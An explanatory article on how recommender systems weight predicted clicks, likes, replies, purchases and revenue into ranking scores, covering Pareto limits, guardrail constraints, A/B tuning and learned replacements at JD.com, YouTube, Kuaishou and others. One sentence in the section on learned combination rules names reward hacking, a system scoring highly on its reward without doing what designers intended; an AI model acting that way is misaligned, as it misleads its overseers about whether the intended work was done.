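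Carrion and colleagues at JD.com calculate the virtual bid, the price of a click, from past data because they observe that decision-makers find it hard to say what a click is worth in money. First they find the highest click rate the system could reach if it ignored revenue, and the highest revenue it could reach if it ignored clicks. No arrangement achieves both, so they look for the virtual bid that comes closest to both. If clicks reach 97% of their maximum and revenue 96%, the distance from the two maximums is √(3² + 4²) = 5 percentage points.

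This spares managers from deciding how to weigh clicks against revenue, but the distance formula still gives them equal weight, because it treats a one-point shortfall in either as equally bad. That is a convention, and nothing in JD.com's data could show that it is the right one for the company, let alone for its customers.

### Engagement that already contains money

An organic score without a revenue term can still raise revenue. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) reports an A/B test in which LinkedIn changed how it finds suggested posts but not the final ranking stages. Revenue rose by 0.8% because members scrolled further and interacted more. It rose by 3.29% among members who visit rarely or have few connections. These members depend more on suggested posts.

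If a comment today leads to more scrolling and more advertisements tomorrow, part of the value λ places on a comment is future revenue. A company interested only in profit would still set λ above zero and protect engagement up to a point. An engagement floor is therefore weak evidence that a company is giving up profit for its users' sake. To tell whether it is, an outsider would need to know λ and how much later income an interaction brings, and companies publish neither.

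### Sales and margin in shops

In a shop the chain of predictions ends with a purchase, which has a price. The expected sales from showing a product are

predicted click rate × predicted purchase rate after a click × price

Replacing the price with the margin gives expected profit. Scores based on purchases, sales or profit can rank the same items differently. In this invented example, a lamp competes with a fan.

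| | Lamp | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Chance of a purchase after a click | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Chance of a purchase** | **0.005** | **0.008** |
| Price | $40 | $30 |
| **Expected sales** | **$0.20** | **$0.24** |
| Margin | $12 | $6 |
| **Expected margin** | **$0.060** | **$0.048** |

The fan ranks first by purchases and by sales, but the lamp ranks first by margin, even though customers are 60% more likely to buy the fan.

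A shop may not want to go that far, since a satisfied buyer may come back. It can add a fixed amount to the margin for each completed purchase, much as JD.com adds a virtual bid to each click. The lamp and the fan tie when that amount is $4, so a shop that ranks the lamp first is treating a purchase as worth less than $4 beyond the immediate profit.

Another design uses margin only to settle near-ties. The shop might rank products by the chance of a purchase, then move a more profitable product up only if its chance is within 5% of that of the product above. The lamp would stay below the fan because its chance is 37.5% lower. This keeps the shop from ranking a high-margin product above one that people are much more likely to buy. However, the shop would accept a drop of up to 5% in expected purchases for one extra cent of margin, but refuse a 6% drop for an extra $20.

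Ranking by margin also gives the shop a reason to raise prices. At $45 the lamp's margin would be $17, so its score would rise unless the chance of a purchase fell by more than 29%. Ranking by purchases discourages higher prices, since they can only make a purchase less likely.

Shops that sell advertising have both kinds of money to combine. *Optimally Integrating Ad Auction into E-Commerce Platforms* (2020) gives an example of a search page with ten places, three advertisements and seven organic products. In the conventional layout the advertisements take the top three places. The alternative ranks everything together by

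0.5 × bid + 0.5 × sales volume

In the example, the best-selling organic product moves from fourth place to second. Sales volume rises from 451.3 to 465.8 and advertising revenue from 21.9 to 22.

By giving sales and advertising income equal weights, the shop favours products that people buy, presumably for the sake of later business. It keeps all of an advertiser's payment, but most of a customer's payment goes on the product. At the lamp's margin of $12 on $40, a dollar of sales leaves the shop 30 cents, so a shop that wanted only immediate profit would give sales a weight of 0.3 for every 1 it gave to advertising income.

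The bid in such a formula isn't an exact measure of revenue either, because winners usually pay less than they bid. An, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Mechanisms for Ads and Organic Items in E-commerce Platforms*, correct for this with a formula from auction theory. If bids are spread evenly between $0 and $2, a bid of *b* counts as 2*b* − 2 dollars, so a bid of $1.50 counts as $1. They multiply the result by the click rate and add a value for the user's experience, which counts whenever the product is shown, whether or not anyone clicks. An organic product gets only the user-experience value, which they assume is at least as high as that of the same product shown as an advertisement. The formula is one of the few with an explicit term for the user that isn't a count of clicks or sales, but the paper is theoretical and leaves open how a shop would measure the user-experience value.

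An and colleagues also consider how sellers might exploit the two lists. The same lamp might appear as an advertisement, which the seller pays for, or as an organic product, which costs the seller nothing. If a lower bid could win the lamp a free place, sellers would have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. To prevent this, whether a product appears as an organic item must not depend on its own seller's bid, although it may depend on other sellers' bids.

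### Commission and discounted royalties

Travel booking sites usually earn a percentage of what the guest pays. Their expected income from showing a hotel is

chance of a booking × price × commission rate

Suppose two hotels both charge $100. One has a 2% chance of a booking and pays 15% commission, so the booking site expects to earn $0.30. The other has a 1.8% chance and pays 18%, so the site expects $0.324. A site that ranked purely by expected income would put the second hotel first, although guests are less likely to book it and gain nothing from the higher commission. Booking.com and Expedia have both run programmes in which a hotel can pay more commission for greater visibility, though neither ranks purely by income.

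Spotify's Discovery Mode applies the same idea to music. Since 2020, Spotify has let artists and labels mark songs they want it to recommend more often in features such as Radio, which plays songs similar to one the listener has chosen, and Autoplay, which keeps playing music when an album or playlist ends. They pay nothing in advance, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from the streams the programme covers. Spotify says that marking a song makes it more likely to be recommended but doesn't guarantee it, and that it recommends songs less if listeners don't respond to them.

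Spotify has not published the size of the increase, but invented numbers can illustrate its effect. Suppose the system ranks songs by the chance that the listener will play them to the end, and multiplies that chance by 1.1 for marked songs. A marked song with a chance of 0.46 would score 0.506 and outrank an unmarked song with a chance of 0.50, but a marked song with a chance of 0.40 would score 0.44 and stay below it. Spotify can therefore truthfully say that it recommends only songs it expects people to like, even though it chooses among those songs partly by what it pays for them. With this boost, Spotify would accept a relative drop of up to about 9% in the chance of completion in return for the discount.

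The advantage depends on other labels not marking their songs. If both of the first two songs are marked, they score 0.506 and 0.55 and return to their original order. The listener hears the same song as before, and Spotify keeps 30% of the royalties whichever song plays.

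## What a weighted sum can and cannot express

A weighted sum of likes and replies, or of revenue and clicks, trades one outcome for the other at a fixed rate, the ratio of their weights. X's August 2026 weights were 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a ten-percentage-point rise in a post's chance of a like offsets a one-point fall in its chance of a reply.

A weighted sum trades a reply against other outcomes at the same rate however likely the reply is. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, prove that only weighted sums, and rules that produce the same order as a weighted sum, have constant rates. People's rates usually vary. Someone who has heard no news all day might give up five songs for one bulletin, but after ten bulletins would not give up one song for another. A weighted sum can't express having enough of something, which is partly why feeds need a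 separate step to add variety.

### Options that no weights select

Scalarisation means combining several objectives into one number so that they can be optimised together. An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is better on one objective without being worse on another. A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a Pareto-optimal option, because any option that was better on one objective and no worse on the rest would have a higher score. But some Pareto-optimal options never get the highest score, whatever the weights.

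Suppose an app has one place to fill and rates three items for usefulness and enjoyment. A notice about a new bus timetable rates (10, 0), a comedy clip (0, 10) and a witty column about the buses (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal. If usefulness has weight *u* and enjoyment has weight *e*, the scores are:

- notice: 10*u*
- column: 4*u* + 4*e*
- clip: 10*e*

The average of the notice's score and the clip's score is 5*u* + 5*e*, which is more than the column's 4*u* + 4*e*. At least one of the two scores at least that average, so the column never ranks first.

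On a graph with usefulness along the bottom and enjoyment up the side, points with the same score lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. As this line slides outwards, the last option it touches has the highest score. The line through the notice and the clip passes through (5, 5), and the column lies between that line and the origin. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes the column before it has passed both of the others, so the column never scores highest.

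*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument of this kind. Weighted sums can find every part of the Pareto-optimal set only if the curve through it bulges towards better outcomes. Even then, evenly spaced weights often find very unevenly spaced options, because each weight corresponds to a slope of the curve. If the column were rated (6, 6), it would win whenever usefulness had between 40% and 60% of the total weight. If it were rated (5.1, 5.1), it would win only between 49% and 51%, and an engineer who tried weights in steps of 20% would miss it.

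Unreachable options are common when a system chooses from a limited number of items. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) considers points scattered at random in a square. As the number of points grows, weighted sums can reach on average between half and five-sixths of the Pareto-optimal points. In experiments, the fraction was close to 0.7.

A feed shows many items, so the column would still appear. It would come second if either objective had more than 60% of the weight, and third if the weights were more equal. The problem is more serious when the system picks only one item, such as the next video to play.

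### Mixing the extremes

If the app tossed a coin between the notice and the clip, it would average (5, 5), better than the column on both objectives. Mixing options in different proportions can produce any average on the straight line between them, which fills in the dent in the curve. More generally, weighted sums can recover the whole Pareto-optimal set if the attainable outcomes, together with everything worse, form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume*, a 2026 paper on engineering design, gives this condition.

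Whether the average is good enough depends on who experiences it. A company that cares about total revenue and total clicks over a million pages loses nothing by showing different mixtures on different pages. A user who sees the notice on Monday and the clip on Tuesday may also be well served. But if the app tosses the coin once for each user, half of them never learn that their bus has moved, and nobody receives (5, 5). Averages are even worse for serious harms, because a children's app that showed a violent video on every tenth visit could have an excellent average.

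Weights alone also can't set the proportions of the mixture. The notice and the clip tie only when the weights are exactly equal, and then every mixture of them has the same score.

### The same weight on a different prediction

A weight is meaningful only together with the prediction it multiplies. X's weight of 0.004 per second of viewing, for example, would have to be 0.24 to give the same score if the model predicted minutes.

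The base rate, or how often an action normally happens, matters in the same way. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026) found about one purchase for every thousand cases without one in live-stream shopping on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform (*Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System*). Such a rare action needs a large weight to affect the order at all, as X's penalty for reports does. According to Twitter's documentation, quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company first set its weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. If the average chance of a like is 2% and that of a purchase is 0.1%, equal contributions require a purchase weight 20 times the like weight. That ratio depends only on how rare purchases are compared with likes, so it would be the same even if every buyer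 regretted the purchase.

The order depends on differences between items, so two terms with equal average contributions can have unequal influence. Suppose the chance of a like varies from 0% to 10% among the candidates, while the chance of a reply varies from 0.9% to 1.1%. With X's weights, likes can change a post's score by up to 0.05 and replies by up to 0.01, although the reply weight is ten times as large.

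British government guidance on comparing policies, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, deals with this through "swing weighting", which weights each criterion by both its importance and the gap between the best and worst options on it. Someone choosing a job may care more about pay than about the commute, but if every job pays within £100 of the others, they should probably choose by commute. Civil servants can work out such weights once for a fixed list of policies, whereas a feed has a new list of candidates at every visit.

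Retraining a model can change the policy even when the weights stay fixed, because it can change the model's calibration, which is the match between predicted chances and actual frequencies. In the earlier example, a complaint about cyclists ranked above a puppy photo when a reply had a weight of 10, and below it when the weight was 4. Suppose the weight is 10 but the model overstates every chance of a reply by a factor of 2.5. Correcting the error has the same effect as cutting the weight to 4, so the puppy photo moves to the top.

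Retraining can also change the order when the old model was right on average. A crude model might give both posts a 2.5% chance of a reply, which would put the puppy photo ahead by 0.45 to 0.30. A better model that correctly estimates the chances as 1% for the photo and 4% for the complaint puts the complaint ahead by the same margin. The engineers' exchange rate is the same, but it is now applied to more accurate predictions. Either way, the team changes what people see even if it only meant to improve the predictions.

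Companies often transform the predictions before adding them up, so that no behaviour dominates just because its numbers are larger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UMRE*, give a typical formula:

score = Σ weight × (scale × prediction + shift)^power

This gives engineers more control, but they must now set four numbers for each behaviour, or 80 for a system with 20 behaviours.

### Counting one impulse three times

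Predicted behaviours also overlap. Suppose a system gives a weight of 1 each to likes, replies, quotes and opening the comments. A recipe has a 6% chance of a like and almost no chance of anything else, so it scores about 0.06. A quarrel has a 3% chance of each of the other three actions, all of which come from the same urge to join in, so it scores 0.09 and ranks above the recipe. If the system counted that urge once, the quarrel would score 0.03 and rank below the recipe. Weighting the four actions equally in effect gives the urge to join in three times the weight of liking.

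Overlap also increases the spread of the sum. If three predictions vary equally and are unrelated, their sum varies about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) as much as one of them, because their ups and downs partly cancel. If they rise and fall together, the sum varies three times as much. Engineers can divide one weight among the overlapping behaviours, but first they have to find out which behaviours share a cause. That may differ by community, since replies may come from anger in one and from friendship in another.

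Overlap can be useful, though. If three unreliable signals all reflect how much someone values an item, adding them averages out some of the errors. Xia and colleagues' model learns how buying, following, liking, commenting and long viewing relate to one another, and uses what they have in common in the ranking score. In a five-day A/B test against a conventionally trained model, it increased purchases by 2.6%, comments by 3.0% and likes by 1.7%.

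The common part may explain little of this gain. On past data, the model's ranking accuracy summed over the five behaviours was 3.752 out of a possible 5. Removing the component that relates the behaviours to one another lowered it only to 3.749. Removing a component that adjusts the importance of each behaviour separately lowered it further, to 3.736. The A/B test also measured only behaviours, so it can't show whether they agree because an item is good or because it is hard to resist.

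### Rules that refuse some trades

A weighted sum lets enough of one outcome make up for a lack of any other, but other rules restrict this. The table applies five rules to the bus notice, the column, the clip and a fourth item, a timetable guide with one good joke, rated (9, 2).

| Rule | Choice among the first three | Choice with the guide added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | Notice or clip | Guide |
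| Highest product | Column | Guide |
| Highest worst rating | Column | Column |
| Most useful item with enjoyment of at least 3 | Column | Column |
| Usefulness first, enjoyment only to break ties | Notice | Notice |

Multiplying the predictions can select the column because the lines of equal score are curved. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, as with YouTube's formula, so multiplying is one way of transforming each prediction before adding. In *xMTF*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list another, which adds a constant to each prediction before taking the logarithm. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the column scores 3.22 and the notice and the clip score 2.40 each. Options such as the column are therefore unreachable when the plain predictions are added, but a sum of transformed predictions can select them.

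Multiplying predictions does not always work better in practice than adding them. *Residual Multi-Task Learner for Applied Ranking* (2024) describes an online shop that had ranked items by multiplying powers of the predicted click and purchase rates. The shop's engineers found that a weighted sum of the chance of a click and the chance of a click followed by a purchase worked better. They suspect that the multiplied score was too sensitive to a single very low prediction.

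The worst-rating rule guards against a low rating on any objective, but it ignores every rating except the lowest. It would choose the column, rated 4 for usefulness and 4 for enjoyment, over an item rated 9 and 3.9, giving up 5 points of usefulness for 0.1 of enjoyment. It also needs a common scale, because it has to compare quantities such as four clicks and three dollars. Designers can rescale the objectives, but the choice of scales then affects how much each objective counts, as weights would.

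Under a strict priority order, the smallest gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second. Predictions are rarely exactly equal, so the second objective would almost never matter. An item with a 2.01% chance of a purchase would always outrank one with a 2.00% chance, however little people enjoyed it. Designers can soften the rule by treating close predictions as ties, as the shop in the earlier example did when it used margin to settle near-ties.

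Limits are easier to combine with a sum. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and removing the options that fail before scoring the rest. The drawback is that a tiny difference in rating can disqualify an item. One that rates 2.99 for enjoyment fails a limit of 3 however useful it is, while one that rates 3.01 passes but gets no credit for exceeding the limit.

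### Why a limit behaves like a weight that adjusts itself

A company can apply a limit to every page or to an average over many pages. It enforces a limit on the average by adjusting a weight, as in LinkedIn's method for mixing advertisements with organic posts.

Suppose the bus app wants as much usefulness as possible while keeping average enjoyment at 3 or more. It ranks items by

usefulness + λ × enjoyment

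where λ starts at 0. After each page, the system adjusts λ, much as Taobao adjusts its charge for advertising space:

new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (3 − enjoyment on that page)

and never lets it fall below 0. The notice comes first while λ is below 1, and each time it appears λ rises by 0.03. Once λ passes 1 the clip comes first, and λ falls by 0.07. In the long run the increases and decreases must balance, so the app shows the notice on seven pages out of ten and the clip on three. The average is (7, 3), which just meets the limit.

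Here λ, the shadow price of enjoyment, settles around 1. If people began to enjoy the notices enough to meet the limit without any clips, λ would fall to 0 and the limit would stop affecting the ranking. If a retrained model halved all its predictions of enjoyment, λ would roughly double, because the system compares the limit with measured rather than predicted enjoyment. With a fixed weight, the same retraining would halve enjoyment's contribution to the score.

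This method never shows the column. If the limit of 3 applied to every page, the app would choose the column each time, for an average of (4, 4). Compared with that, the average limit gives up one point of enjoyment to gain three points of usefulness, but nobody enjoys anything on seven pages out of ten. A company that promises to keep average complaints below a limit therefore promises much less than one that applies the limit to each user.

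Limits and weights can also be used together. Pinterest (2022) described its ranking problem as maximising value for users while keeping the value for creators, for merchants and for advertisers above separate minimums. It tunes weights to get the trade-off it wants, and the formula it uses in production is not purely linear.

Li and Gao propose a softer limit for X. They treat likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Their rule multiplies the usual weighted sum by a number between 0 and 1. This number is 0.5 when the weighted total for replies and quotes equals a threshold, and it falls towards 0 as the total drops below the threshold. Likes then no longer make up for a lack of replies at a constant rate.

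They tested the rule in a simulation built on X's 2023 code and posts about the 2024 American election. In this data, posts linking to unreliable sites already averaged about a third as many views as posts linking to mainstream news. The rule reduced the unreliable posts' share of views by up to 8%. The researchers also tried 2,083 other sets of weights in the ordinary sum. Of these, 74.3% shifted views towards the unreliable posts, and only 1% achieved at least half the rule's effect. X's 2026 weights made no significant difference.

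The simulation probably understates what weights can do on a real feed. Its model makes one set of predictions for each post instead of one for each viewer, and its average chance of a reply is about 25%, far above the rates on real feeds. At the 2023 weight of 13.5, replies supply more than 80% of the average score, so changes to the other weights have little effect. The new rule also works only if replies are thoughtful, because an argument about school uniforms would easily pass the threshold.

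### Why linear sums remain common

*Pantheon* (2025) says a formula with hand-set weights is still the widely accepted approach in the industry, and describes a learned replacement at Kuaishou. Hand-weighted formulas are efficient and easy to deploy, according to Xu and colleagues, and engineers can adjust them without retraining a model. Engineers can also trace a strange result to the term that caused it. The options that a weighted sum can't reach matter little to a company that looks mainly at totals over millions of pages, because mixtures of other options can do as well or better on average.

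Learned rules for combining predictions can adapt to each user and account for satisfaction that shows up only later. But the 2023 survey *Multi-Task Deep Recommender Systems* lists several risks of learning these rules by trial and error. Estimates based on old data may be wrong, experiments may expose users to bad recommendations, and the extra computation costs money. The system may also engage in reward hacking, which means scoring highly on its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

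A learned rule also needs a training target, and users rarely tell a platform how satisfied they are with each item overall. Xu and colleagues therefore train their model to predict a weighted sum of each user's actions, such as likes and follows. The model can give each user different weights in the ranking formula, but its training target still depends on how much each action counts relative to the others.

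## How companies choose and tune the weights

To change a weight, a team usually proposes a new value, such as raising the weight of a reply from 5 to 6, and runs an A/B test. It compares the groups on a north-star metric, the slow-moving, company-wide measure that short-term metrics should predict. This is often retention, the share of users who come back. The team also checks guardrail metrics, which a change may not worsen beyond a set limit. If replies rise by 2%, viewing time falls by 0.5% and the change in retention is too small to detect, the team has to judge whether the new weight is better.

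*Pantheon* describes how Kuaishou's engineers used to tune the formula for live streams. They collected millions of past recommendations, together with what viewers did, and had a program search for the weights that ranked them best. They measured the quality of a ranking with a second weighted sum, for example 2 × its accuracy for clicks + 5 × its accuracy for long views. Experts chose the 2 and the 5 to reflect how much each action mattered to the business. Weights that did well on past data didn't always do well with live users, so the engineers then adjusted them by hand and ran A/B tests.

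LinkedIn developers used to spend days re-estimating the weights after every significant change, according to *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018). Gupta and Ouyang, two LinkedIn engineers, add that the weights have non-linear effects on the metrics, so a team that has tested a reply weight of 6 can't predict the effect of 7 by linear extrapolation.

### Why short tests favour fast-moving metrics

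A single A/B test can take a week or longer (Facebook, *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests*, 2018), and companies have many changes to test, so they prefer metrics that give a clear answer quickly.

Suppose a new weight raises likes by 2% and lowers the share of users who return the next day from 50% to 49.95%. If the average user gives five likes during the test, with a standard deviation of 15, about 170,000 users in each group are enough to distinguish the rise in likes from chance. Detecting the fall in retention takes about 7.7 million users in each group. A test with a million users per group would show a clear gain in likes and no detectable loss in retention, so the team would probably launch the change. A team that makes many such decisions will launch changes that raise likes, including some that slowly drive people away.

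Short tests also miss how the people who make posts respond to new weights. Milli and colleagues note that these producers take time to adapt and to share what works. If only a small fraction of users get a new weight for clicks, few producers will rewrite their headlines to suit it, so the weight can look better in the test than it does a year after launch.

### Searching with fewer tests

With 13 weights and only three possible values for each, there are about 1.6 million combinations. Bayesian optimisation tests a few of them and uses the results to predict the rest. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, describe how they used it on Facebook's News Feed:

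1. They tested 20 varied combinations on live users and another 100 in a simulator, which replayed past sessions with the new weights and added up the predicted comments, clicks and so on.
2. They fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process to each metric. It assumes that similar weights have similar effects, so it predicts an untested combination mainly from its neighbours and becomes less certain as they get further away. Their version also learned how simulated results relate to live ones, because the simulator tended to exaggerate effects.
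3. They used the model to pick 30 promising combinations and ran those in the simulator.
4. They updated the model and tested the best eight to ten on live users.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4, then kept the best combination that stayed within the limits on other metrics.

In step 3, a "promising" combination is one with a high expected improvement over the best combination so far. Suppose one combination is sure to raise the objective by 0.5%, while another is equally likely to raise it by 2% or lower it by 2%. The company doesn't have to launch a failure, so a fall counts as zero and the risky combination has an expected improvement of 1%. The method then multiplies each expected improvement by the chance of meeting the guardrails. If that chance is 40% for the risky combination and 90% for the safe one, the values become 0.40% and 0.45%, and the safe one looks better.

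One search covered 13 parameters with three limits. Most of the first 20 combinations tested broke a limit, and none of the others beat the settings staff had tuned by hand, but the next 20 included clearly better ones. Four other searches, over 10 to 20 parameters, needed 40 to 50 live tests each. LinkedIn reported that its own automated method, published in 2018, had eliminated manual tuning.

These methods find good weights for whatever objective the company sets. Letham and Bakshy's example is a team that wants to maximise "meaningful interactions" while limiting the damage to other metrics. If that objective is a poor measure of what users need, a better search will find weights that score higher on it but won't correct the problem.

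### Keeping guardrails in place at YouTube

Retraining a model can put tuned weights out of date. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how YouTube resets some of its weights automatically, for example every day. For each secondary metric with a guardrail, the system looks for the smallest weights that keep the metric above its floor:

minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

subject to metricᵢ ≥ floorᵢ for every *i*

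A metric that is already above its floor needs no weight.

YouTube's system can estimate the effects of new weights without a new A/B test for each set. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube puts two randomly chosen videos in prominent positions and records how people respond. To estimate the effect on likes, the system works out which video in each pair would rank higher under the new weights and calculates how often people liked those videos. Across 100 past A/B tests, the estimates for one metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the real changes.

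To test the method, the engineers made a change to a model that they knew would lower one of the secondary metrics. The metric fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatic one. The smaller fall is still almost three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes.

YouTube also calculates separate weights for each experimental model. Otherwise a new model might seem to improve the main objective only because it did worse on a secondary one.

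### Learning the weights from random variation

ShareChat, an Indian social media company, used to look for weights that made the ranking score correlate as closely as possible with retention, then adjust them over several rounds of A/B tests. Correlation can mislead because keen users may both comment more and come back more often, in which case showing everyone more posts that attract comments won't bring more people back.

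Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, avoided this problem by giving 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks. They then estimated how any new set of weights would have done by counting some users more than others:

estimated reward = Σ (ratio × reward) ÷ Σ ratio

The ratio is the probability of a user's weights under the new policy divided by their probability in the experiment. If half of the users have a ratio of 2 and used the app on five days, and the other half have a ratio of 0.5 and used it on four, the estimate is (2 × 5 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 2.5 = 4.8 days.

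A program that picks the weights with the highest estimate will tend to pick ones whose estimates are high by chance. Jeunen and colleagues therefore maximised the lower end of the estimate's margin of error. The margin is wide when few users had similar weights, so the program avoids weights with little evidence.

Retention was too noisy to learn from. Even with millions of users, the margin of error included a rise of 300%, which no change of weights could plausibly cause. The team replaced retention with a "learnt reward", a metric fitted to past A/B tests so that it would detect changes in the north star metric with less data. They then tested the new weights for two weeks on two short-video platforms. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the changes.

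| Metric | First platform, 6.4 million users | Second platform, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, but on the first one retention may not have changed at all. The learnt reward is a proxy for retention, so a gain in it doesn't guarantee a gain in retention, the outcome the company itself wants.

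### Kuaishou's replacements for the formula

Kuaishou has gone further and removed hand-written formulas from some of its services. In the live-streaming system that *Pantheon* describes, a neural network gives each stream a single score, using the ranking model's internal calculations and information about the user and the stream. The network learns to make this score predict clicks, long views, follows and other behaviours. Its training error is a weighted sum of the errors for each behaviour, so the system still uses weights, but in training instead of in a formula.

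The system adjusts those weights automatically by comparing a challenger model with the current one. If the challenger ranks more accurately for every behaviour, it replaces the current model. Otherwise, the system slightly raises the weight of the behaviour with the largest gap and repeats the comparison. No one has to decide how many clicks are worth one follow, as long as some change improves accuracy for both.

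In A/B tests in four parts of the service, 0.5% to 1.7% more users clicked on a stream than with the old formula, and watch time rose by 0.3% to 1.8%. Both are measures of engagement, so they don't show whether viewers were more satisfied.

He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, report on a similar replacement in Kuaishou's main video feed. It is trained partly by comparing videos that a user has seen. Videos that led to several positive actions, such as a like and a share, rank above those that led to only one, which rank above those that led to none. This rule needs no weights, but it can still count one impulse several times, for example when someone both comments on and shares a video of a quarrel.

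The model also learns to match the order given by each separate prediction, and the system gives more weight to any prediction whose order the model matches less well than before. Compared with the old formula, time in the app rose by 1.4% and a seven-day retention metric by 0.2% in one part of the app, while likes fell by 0.3% in another. A version with fixed training weights raised watch time by 1.7% but cut comments and shares by 7–8%.

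An early version predicted likes and follows better on past data, yet both fell when it went live. He and colleagues explain this with the example of a user who has 20 seconds to spend. One video lasts 20 seconds and has an 80% chance of an interaction, another lasts 10 seconds and has a 70% chance, and a third lasts 5 seconds and has a 40% chance. The first video uses all 20 seconds and gives 0.8 expected interactions, while the two shorter videos together take 15 seconds and give 1.1. The engineers therefore divided each predicted chance by the predicted viewing time. Without this correction, follows fell by 7.9% and shares by 10.8%.

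### The best weights for a user

All these methods require the company to choose a target. Milli and colleagues ask which weights would be best for users and for the producers who compete for their attention.

The model has one user and two producers, each with one item. On reflection, the user would value one item more than the other. The system ranks the items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, and the user does well if the more valuable item comes first.

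Two properties of a behaviour matter for the user. Its value-faithfulness is how much more often it occurs on items the user values than on items the user does not. Its noise is the error in the system's predictions, which is larger when there is less data to learn from. Let VF be a behaviour's value-faithfulness, σ² the variance of its noise and *w* its weight. The better item's score is higher by Σ *w* × VF on average, and random errors in the two scores blur that gap. The chance that the better item comes first is

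Φ( Σ *w* VF ÷ √(2 Σ *w*²σ²) )

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability using the normal curve. The 2 is there because both items' predictions contain errors.

Raising one weight slightly widens the average gap in proportion to VF and increases the noise in proportion to *w*σ². At the best weights, every behaviour must offer the same gain per unit of added noise, or shifting weight between them would help. VF ÷ (*w*σ²) is therefore equal for all behaviours, which gives the result:

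best weight ∝ VF ÷ σ²

Suppose a user likes 30% of the items they value and 5% of the others, and clicks on 50% of the items they value and 40% of the others. A like then has a value-faithfulness of 0.25 and a click has 0.10. Likes are rarer, so the system predicts them less accurately. Let the prediction noise have a standard deviation of 0.25 for likes and 0.10 for clicks. These values are deliberately large to make the effect easy to see.

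| | Value-faithfulness | Noise variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| Click | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |

The click should get 2.5 times the weight of the like, even though a like is better evidence of what the user values. The next table shows how often the better item comes first under different weights.

| Weight of a like : weight of a click | Better item first |
|---|---|
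| Likes only, or clicks only | 76% |
| 2.5 : 1, in proportion to value-faithfulness | 79% |
| 1 : 1 | 82% |
| 1 : 2.5, the best weights | 84% |

If more data halved the noise in predicted likes, the like's ratio would rise from 4 to 16, and the like should then get more weight than the click. So the weights that are best for users depend partly on how much data the company has.

The formula also gives a reason for putting large weights on rare actions. If an action becomes ten times rarer and its noise, σ, also falls to a tenth, then VF falls to a tenth and σ² to a hundredth, so the best weight is ten times larger.

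The model assumes that prediction errors for different behaviours are unrelated, which is doubtful when one impulse leads a user to take several actions. In Milli and colleagues' simulations of rankings with many items, the formula matched the best weights when all valued items attracted similar behaviour, but not when some attracted many more clicks or recommendations than others.

### When producers compete for the weights

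Producers can also try to raise a behaviour without improving the item, for example by writing a misleading headline. In the model, an effort *e* costs ½*Ae*², where *A* is larger for behaviours that are harder to manipulate. Each producer keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains in the chance of ranking first. The result is

effort on a behaviour = *f* × *w* ÷ *A*

where *f* is how much the chance of ranking first rises with a small increase in the score.

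Both producers face the same costs, so they make the same effort and raise their scores equally. Their order and the user's best weights do not change, but both have wasted their effort.

If likes are four times as costly to manipulate as clicks, the weights that are best for the user lead producers to put ten times as much effort into attracting clicks as into attracting likes. Wasted effort is lowest when about 95% of the total weight is on likes. Compared with the user's best weights, this cuts producers' costs to about an eighth, but the better item comes first 76% of the time instead of 84%.

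More noise always hurts the user, but producers can be better off with either a lot of noise or very little. If the ranking is almost random, or if the better item is almost certain to win, extra effort achieves little, so producers don't make it.

The finding that manipulation leaves users unharmed depends on producers being equally good at it. If one producer is better at writing misleading headlines, their efforts no longer cancel out and the worse item may win more often. Milli and colleagues also point out that the finding would not hold if effort improved the items. Putting weight on behaviours that good work can increase would then help users.

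### The test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared publicly on Facebook. The dataset includes the number of views each link received and how often people chose each of six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. They used links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, which received 90% of all link views.

The data contains no record of what users valued, so the researchers assumed that users who gave a link a "love" reaction valued it. They measured the value-faithfulness of every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They estimated the noise by recalculating the predictions on 100 random resamples of the data. They used each month's data to set the weights for ranking the next month's links.

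They compared the formula's weights with weights based on value-faithfulness alone, which ignored noise, and with Facebook's own weights from the time, which gave each of the other five reactions five times the weight of a like. The formula put the most weight on love and wow, while value-faithfulness alone favoured love and like.

The formula's top links had more total value than those of either alternative. They also included less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from websites that experts rated higher for quality.

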